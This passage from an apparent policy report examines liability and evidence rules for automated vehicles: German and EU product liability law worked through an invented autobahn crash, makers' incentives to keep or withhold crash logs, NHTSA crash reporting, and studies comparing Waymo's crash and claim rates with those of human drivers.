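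A 2021 law allows Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas and divides the duties among three parties. The keeper maintains the vehicle, a technical supervisor can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre remotely, and the manufacturer must assess the risks and show that the electronics are secure. The keeper must store much more data than under the 2017 law, including the software version, speed, weather and external commands. This requirement covers near misses as well as accidents, whereas the UN's negotiators postponed deciding whether to include near misses. The fleet operator, which may be a different company from the manufacturer, therefore holds important evidence.

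An invented Level 3 crash shows how the German and EU rules apply together. Jana buys a new car in 2027. In 2028, she is reading her email while it drives itself along an autobahn at 90 km/h in daylight. The car never prompts her to take over. It fails to follow a line of cones and hits Emre, a freelance surveyor working in the closed lane. His injuries cost €400,000, and the crash destroys a €20,000 measuring instrument that he used only for work.

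Emre claims from Jana's insurer. He has to show that the crash injured him, but not whether Jana or the software was driving. The insurer pays him €420,000.

The insurer then gets the log that the 2017 law requires. It shows that the system was on and issued no takeover request, so Jana didn't ignore one, but it doesn't show why the car missed the cones.

Finally, the insurer sues the maker. Under German law, it can take over Emre's claim once it has paid him, and Article 5 of the directive allows claims by those who have taken over a victim's rights. It should therefore benefit from the disclosure rules and presumptions too. It can recover at most €400,000 this way, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The directive also excludes the damage to Jana's car, because the car is itself the defective product.

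How much the insurer recovers also depends on what Jana did. Under the German government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), parties liable for the same damage divide it mainly according to how far each caused it. If warning lights made the closed lane obvious and the court attributed 20 per cent of the damage to Jana's side, the insurer would recover €320,000.

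If the maker discloses sensor data showing that its software misclassified the cones as harmless, the insurer has good evidence of a defect. If the maker defies a disclosure order, the court presumes a defect. If the maker says the car saved no sensor data, the insurer can argue that driving into a closed lane in daylight is an obvious malfunction, or that a defect is likely but too difficult to prove. A British insurer with so little data might drop the case, but a German one would have a reasonable chance of winning.

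The insurer should copy the log early, because the log may be deleted before the time limit for suing the maker expires. That three-year limit starts only when the claimant knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If a recall in 2030 first revealed the defect, the claimant could sue until 2033, but the 2017 law would require the log to be deleted in 2031.

### When a presumption is cheaper than a log

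These rules give a maker a reason to keep good logs, because a log is usually the best evidence that its car was not at fault. But a log can also prove that the car was at fault, and the maker might then prefer to face a presumption that it has some chance of rebutting.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each disputed crash is worth €400,000 and a complete log always shows whether the software was at fault. Without a log, the maker rebuts a presumption of defect 30 per cent of the time. If the court doesn't presume a defect, the claimant loses.

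| Maker's average cost per disputed crash | Software at fault in 20% of crashes | Software at fault in 80% of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | €80,000 | €320,000 |
| No log, and the court always presumes a defect | €280,000 | €280,000 |
| No log, and the court presumes a defect half the time | €140,000 | €140,000 |

The maker with the better software saves money by keeping logs in either case. The other maker saves money by not keeping them, even if courts always presume a defect. In practice, that maker would probably find the presumption harder to rebut than is assumed in the table.

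The temptation to hide the log is greater after a crash, when the maker can read it before deciding whether to disclose it. If the log proves a defect, disclosing it costs €400,000, while hiding it costs €280,000 on average if the presumption is the only consequence. Disclosure can also affect other cases, because the recitals let a court find a car defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If 40 other people had similar claims, disclosing the log could cost the maker another €16 million. A presumed defect would arguably not affect other cases in this way.

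So the presumption alone is not enough to make a company disclose a damaging log. The directive leaves further penalties to national law. In Germany, deceiving a court to avoid paying a claim can be criminal fraud, which should deter most managers from lying about a file they know exists but does much less to prevent a careless search. The presumption also works only if the court knows there is something to disclose, which was the plaintiffs' problem in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

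A company that never recorded the data has nothing to disclose, so this presumption doesn't apply to it. The recitals partly deal with this by saying courts should also presume a defect if a product lacks the means to log information that the law requires. But Article 10 applies only to safety rules meant to protect against the damage the claimant suffered, and a maker could argue that a recorder doesn't protect anyone from being hit. The recital also mentions only missing equipment, not a working recorder that has overwritten its data.

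The directive therefore gives makers a fairly strong reason to keep the logs that recorder rules already require, and a weaker one to save anything more. Those rules may not require the sensor data and software versions that would explain a crash like Emre's. The European Commission must publish its first evaluation of the directive by December 2030, which may be too early to show how makers have responded.

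### Objections from industry and consumers

The German insurance association GDV complained in its January 2026 *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that supporters of the new rules had claimed gaps in victims' protection without empirical evidence. The criticism is fair, since the recitals describe claimants' difficulties without giving figures. But people who can't get evidence often don't sue, so the gap would be hard to measure. GDV also predicts more and longer lawsuits and much higher costs, which it admits it can't yet quantify. It discusses the costs for makers' liability insurers but not the money that motor insurers, like Jana's, could recover from makers.

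In *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German chambers of commerce (DIHK) argue that disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure, under which neither side traditionally has to help the other win. DIHK also says that companies will have to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. That could be a real burden for a small sensor supplier, but a carmaker needs much of the same documentation to get its vehicles approved. When the only detailed record of a crash is on the defendant's server, the traditional principle favours the defendant.

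According to Germany's Lobbyregister (2026), the industry federation BDI sees a risk of abusive lawsuits and wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly. The requirement that a claim be plausible should stop the weakest claims, but a company may still settle a doubtful case to avoid disclosing its software in court.

The German government estimates that the disclosure rules will cost all German companies together about €26,000 a year. That seems far too low if claimants make much use of disclosure, since an expert analysis of one serious automated crash could cost more.

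Consumer groups objected that the directive doesn't go far enough. BEUC, which represents them at EU level, had campaigned for a full reversal of the burden of proof, so that a victim would have to prove only the damage. The directive stops short of this, on the ground that risk should be shared fairly. This compromise is more convincing for cars than for most products, because countries such as Germany compensate road victims through the keeper's insurer anyway, and insurers are better able than an injured person to argue about what is "likely".

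BEUC also wanted to abolish the development-risk defence, while GDV considers the defence necessary to keep the risks insurable. A maker that uses machine learning could argue that nobody could have known its network would misread a particular arrangement of cones. But this argument is tested against the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, and the test continues to apply while the maker controls the software. Once one such crash became known, the maker would find it very hard to use the argument again.

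### Which countries have changed their law

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 member states less than four months before the 9 December deadline.

| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| New law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
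| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since passed its law. The Bundestag scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the bill had passed. The new rules apply there from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria is running late, and its government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

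A claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company, though courts must interpret existing national law to fit the directive as far as they can. If the same model of car crashed in Munich and Vienna on the same day, only the Munich claimant might be sure of getting the new presumptions.

The directive is meant to prevent differences between national laws, but some remain even among countries that are ready to apply it. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes the development-risk defence while Germany keeps it. Finland and Sweden also propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. The directive doesn't expressly allow this looser wording, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

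### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault, such as a claim that a fleet operator had supervised its robotaxis carelessly. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did.

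The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement" in its work programme for that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules. Neither argument fits cars very well, because the product liability directive already treats driving software much like the charger, and the AI Act regulates AI systems but doesn't provide compensation for people they injure.

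In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain. For road crashes, the gaps mostly affect claims against careless operators and claims for business losses. For example, if Jana's insurer wants the maker to pay for Emre's €20,000 instrument, it has to rely on ordinary German negligence law, without the directive's presumptions.

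## Waymo and US crash reporting: claims and reports as measures of safety

The EU directive is too new to have affected crash rates. American law has had longer to affect them, because Waymo has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020. Two sources of data show how Waymo's cars have performed, the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA and the claims that people make against Waymo for injuries and damage.

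### What companies must report to NHTSA

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers to file crash reports. The agency loosened the order in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes public speculation earlier that year that the agency would repeal the order.

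| Most serious feature of the crash | ADS (Levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
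| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The duty to report a crash applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting because its system switched off just before impact, as Autopilot did in Key Largo. The duty also covers crashes in which the automated vehicle touches nothing. If an automated car cuts in front of a motorcyclist and he hits a barrier, its maker must report the crash once it hears an allegation that the car contributed, even from a news story. If he swerves and stays upright, the maker doesn't have to report it. NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

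Before the amendment, companies had to report serious crashes within one day and again after ten days, and they had to report any ADS crash, however slight the contact. Several companies often had to report the same crash. The amendment's longer deadline probably does little harm to safety. Cruise's failure in San Francisco was leaving the dragging out of its report, though its staff knew about it within hours.

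Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was built for, and the written narrative of the crash. They must mark the specific words and justify the request. NHTSA still sees everything, but an outsider may learn only that a robotaxi hit a cyclist, not which one turned across the other's path. The maximum penalty for late, incomplete or false reports is $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise paid $1.5 million under its federal consent order.

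The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

A count of these reports can't show whether a fleet is safe, because it leaves out the distance driven and includes scrapes that no human driver would report. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to use the reports to make a fair comparison. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

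The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under manual control, were not really crashes, or were too poorly described, which left 736. They read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no human driver inside.

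The comparison group was every human driver in a police-reported crash in the same urban areas and years. The researchers left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
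| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval, which allows for chance in the counts, runs from 60 to 75 per cent fewer crashes. Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently among the cities, but this hardly affects the result. If human drivers had covered Waymo's mileage in each city at their usual crash rates there, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 per cent fewer.

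The judgement about which crashes to count matters more. The researchers counted every "maybe" against Waymo, and these made up 39 of the 64 crashes counted. They set aside 308 other driverless Waymo incidents as too minor. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 140 of those, or 45 per cent, belonged in the count. Police involvement appears in the reports of 16 per cent of all the incidents that the researchers judged too minor. Adding that share of the 308 would still leave Waymo's rate 44 per cent lower than the human rate.

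Some of the narrower results are much weaker. Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, but nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. It had three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether it does better or worse than humans. It had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. The human figures also cover larger areas than Waymo's. The San Francisco figures, for example, include Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself.

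Being safer than the average human driver isn't enough to meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo's results also don't cover freeways or any other company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash. A company with a poor record has a reason to withhold its mileage.

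Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage reports by month and place, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately. They also want a standard scale for injuries and damage, a record of who or what was driving just before impact, and a ban on blacking out whole narratives. Nearly all the narratives they read had something blacked out. As fleets grow, reading hundreds of narratives by hand will soon be impractical. In May, NHTSA had already turned down most requests for changes and described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects.

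Researchers can partly work around the missing mileage by comparing crashes that happened in similar conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The automated and assisted vehicles were less likely to crash in most of the matched scenarios. This method gives relative odds but can't produce a crash rate. The result is also hard to apply to robotaxis because it combines automated driving with driver assistance.

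### Counting claims instead of crashes

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to use third-party liability claims as a different measure. In these claims, somebody seeks payment for an injury or damaged property. The two companies compared claims against Waymo with claims against private drivers in the same zip codes.

The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims and concluded that its cars were significantly safer than human drivers. Property damage claims came to 0.78 per million miles, against 3.26 for humans, a reduction of 76 per cent. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) objects that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured people drove. The criticism is fair, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. If people drove 20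 per cent further than estimated, the reduction would still be 71 per cent.

The absence of injury claims was limited evidence of safety, because zero claims over so few miles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 claims per million miles.

The second study covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the study as finding property damage claims 88 per cent lower and injury claims 92 per cent lower than for human drivers overall. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The ranges in the last column are fairly wide because the claim counts were small. They come from a standard calculation that treats the human benchmark as exact.

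| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Made against Waymo | Reduction | Range compatible with the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% | 78–95% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% | 72–99% |

Waymo published the second study, and four of its six authors also worked on the company's own crash comparison. The IIHS researchers are more independent, though two of them had earlier worked with people from Waymo and Swiss Re to write guidance on such comparisons. The studies' results point in the same direction despite their different methods, which makes that finding more credible.

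Claims against Waymo come closer than crash counts to measuring harm for which Waymo may be responsible. If a van runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi, the robotaxi has been in a crash, but the van's insurer will normally pay and nobody will claim against Waymo. Using claims also avoids having to judge what a reasonable person would report to the police.

But the number of claims also depends on how people behave after a crash, which can make Waymo look more or less safe than it is. People may be more willing to claim against a rich technology company than against a neighbour. A robotaxi's passengers can also claim against Waymo, whereas a human driver can't claim against herself. Other factors can reduce the number of claims. Injured people often have two years or more to sue, so the most recent miles always look a little safer than they were. A company might privately settle minor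 damage such as a scraped door, and its cameras could discourage both false claims and genuine ones that are hard to prove.

That last possibility matters if claims are used to measure accountability. In the earlier example of the sensor upgrade, investigators could trace only 40 per cent of crashes to the maker. If people claimed only when they could trace the crash, a maker could cut its claims by more than half without preventing any crashes. This probably explains little of Waymo's result, because a robotaxi with its company's name on the door is easy to identify. It could be a serious problem with privately owned cars, where the victim may not know that software was driving.

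### Whether liability explains the record

Waymo seems to be the kind of company economists had in mind. It develops the software and operates the fleet, so it can expect to pay when its cars cause harm, and it has a low crash rate. These facts alone don't show that the expectation of paying made the cars safe.

The damages Waymo avoided seem too small to explain why it built its robotaxis so carefully, at least for the years in the IIHS study. At the human rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 74 injury crashes, but it had 14. If each of the 60 avoided crashes would have cost $100,000 in damages (an illustrative figure), Waymo saved $6 million over three and a half years. GM, by comparison, spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing a permit or the public's trust would also cost a company far more than $6 million. Juries can award much more than $100,000 for a crash,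 as in *Benavides v. Tesla*, but they rarely do.

Damages should matter more as the fleet grows. On the same assumption, the lower injury rate is worth about 12 cents a mile, which is a lot for a business trying to compete with taxis over billions of miles.

Cruise is a useful comparison because it operated in San Francisco under the same courts and regulators as Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to report to the police, against 18 per cent of Waymo's. These figures are shares of reported crashes, not crash rates, and the two companies drove in different places and years. Both faced the same liability law, but Cruise plainly behaved differently from Waymo when it had to explain a crash. Engineering culture, the owner's patience and the fear of bad publicity could each account for the difference.

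Waymo's openness is just as hard to interpret. A company that publishes its mileage may be responding to regulators, trying to attract passengers or preparing for lawsuits. To separate these motives, researchers would need something like the aircraft study, using a change in liability that affected some vehicles and not others. They would also need mileage from every operator to see what the companies with worse records did.

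### Recalls for faults that hit nobody

Waymo's cars have also had faults that neither claims nor crash reports would reveal. The company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

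A robotaxi may pass stopped school buses many times before anyone is hurt. If it doesn't hit anyone or anything, there is no injury claim and no crash to report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, so the agency has to rely on complaints, news stories and manufacturers' separate duty to report safety defects.

The recalls are good evidence that Waymo can correct a fault across its whole fleet after deployment, but weaker evidence that liability makes it do so. Federal law requires a company to recall vehicles with a safety defect whether or not anyone has sued, and Waymo also had to consider regulators and parents. The recalls do not contradict the IIHS result, because a fleet with a low crash rate can still have a specific fault, and the study did not cover the freeway fault.

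Some faults lead to collisions. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. If the agency publishes the car's data in as much detail as it did for the Tempe crash, those data may show more about how the software responds to children than the whole claims record does.

### Federal and state rules in late 2026

The US has no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would develop one, starting with public comment on the "behavioral competencies" a vehicle should have and how to test them. He wants the rules to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know with certainty whether it complies, and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA has proposed dropping the manual brake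 pedal requirement for driverless vehicles and wants to drop others, such as the one for mirrors. The agency could therefore remove some equipment requirements well before it sets any for driving.

A federal standard would affect lawsuits too. Under federal law, complying with a safety standard doesn't exempt a company from common-law liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag, because the federal standard had deliberately let makers choose among several kinds of restraint. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a claim over a seat belt because giving makers a choice was not an important aim of the relevant standard. So if an NHTSA standard expressly let companies choose how to detect a school bus, a victim might be unable to argue that Waymo should have used another method. A standard that set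 only a minimum would still allow that claim.

States have mostly regulated permission to operate and traffic offences. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report collisions with any property damage, which is stricter than the federal rule. A law that took effect there in July 2026 lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator for traffic offences and requires a recording device in the vehicle. Since May 2026, it has also required commercial driverless services to have state authorisation, which is based largely on the company's own certification. Who pays an injured person still depends on each state's ordinary tort law, not on these rules.

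Congress has tried to write a national framework since 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act. That bill would have stopped states from setting their own performance rules but preserved common-law claims. The Senate's version stalled in 2018, partly over whether companies could force injured passengers into private arbitration. In early 2026, House members used the same name for a bill that would require developers to prepare a safety case.

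### Whether lawsuits delay safer cars

Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the industry that profits from injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Based on the IIHS figures, replacing 100 million miles of human driving with Waymo's would result in about 120 fewer injury crashes, so a delay could mean more injuries. That estimate probably overstates the benefit, because robotaxis also drive empty between passengers and so add to traffic.

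Trial lawyers have a financial interest in crashes and companies have one in avoiding lawsuits, so motives don't settle the argument. The argument that lawsuits hold back safe services would be more convincing with an example of one they had stopped. Waymo expanded from one city to several while fully exposed to lawsuits. Its freeway service stopped because of how the cars drove, and Cruise lost its permits because of its car's behaviour and the company's silence. Liability may well have shrunk the small aircraft industry, but those makers faced claims over planes they could no longer change.

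Consumer advocates answer that the right to sue matters more while there is no federal driving standard, since a court may be the only place where anyone examines a design before a regulator does. Lawsuits also make evidence public, as *Benavides* did. Arbitration usually keeps it private, but it binds only people who agreed to it, such as passengers who accepted an app's terms, and not pedestrians.

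Some limits on liability in this debate have little to do with automation. A 2023 Texas law, for example, makes it much harder to hold a ride-hailing platform liable for a crash that one of its human drivers caused. Platforms argue that the driver is an independent person with insurance and a duty of care. That argument fails for a robotaxi, which has no human driver, and a similar limit would protect the company whose software was driving.

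Both kinds of limit could still apply to the same crash. In Austin, passengers can book a Waymo car through Uber, so an injured passenger might have a claim against the company that developed the software, the one that maintains the car or the one that took the booking. Lawmakers could reasonably protect Uber from liability if it only passed on the booking and Waymo remained fully liable for the driving.
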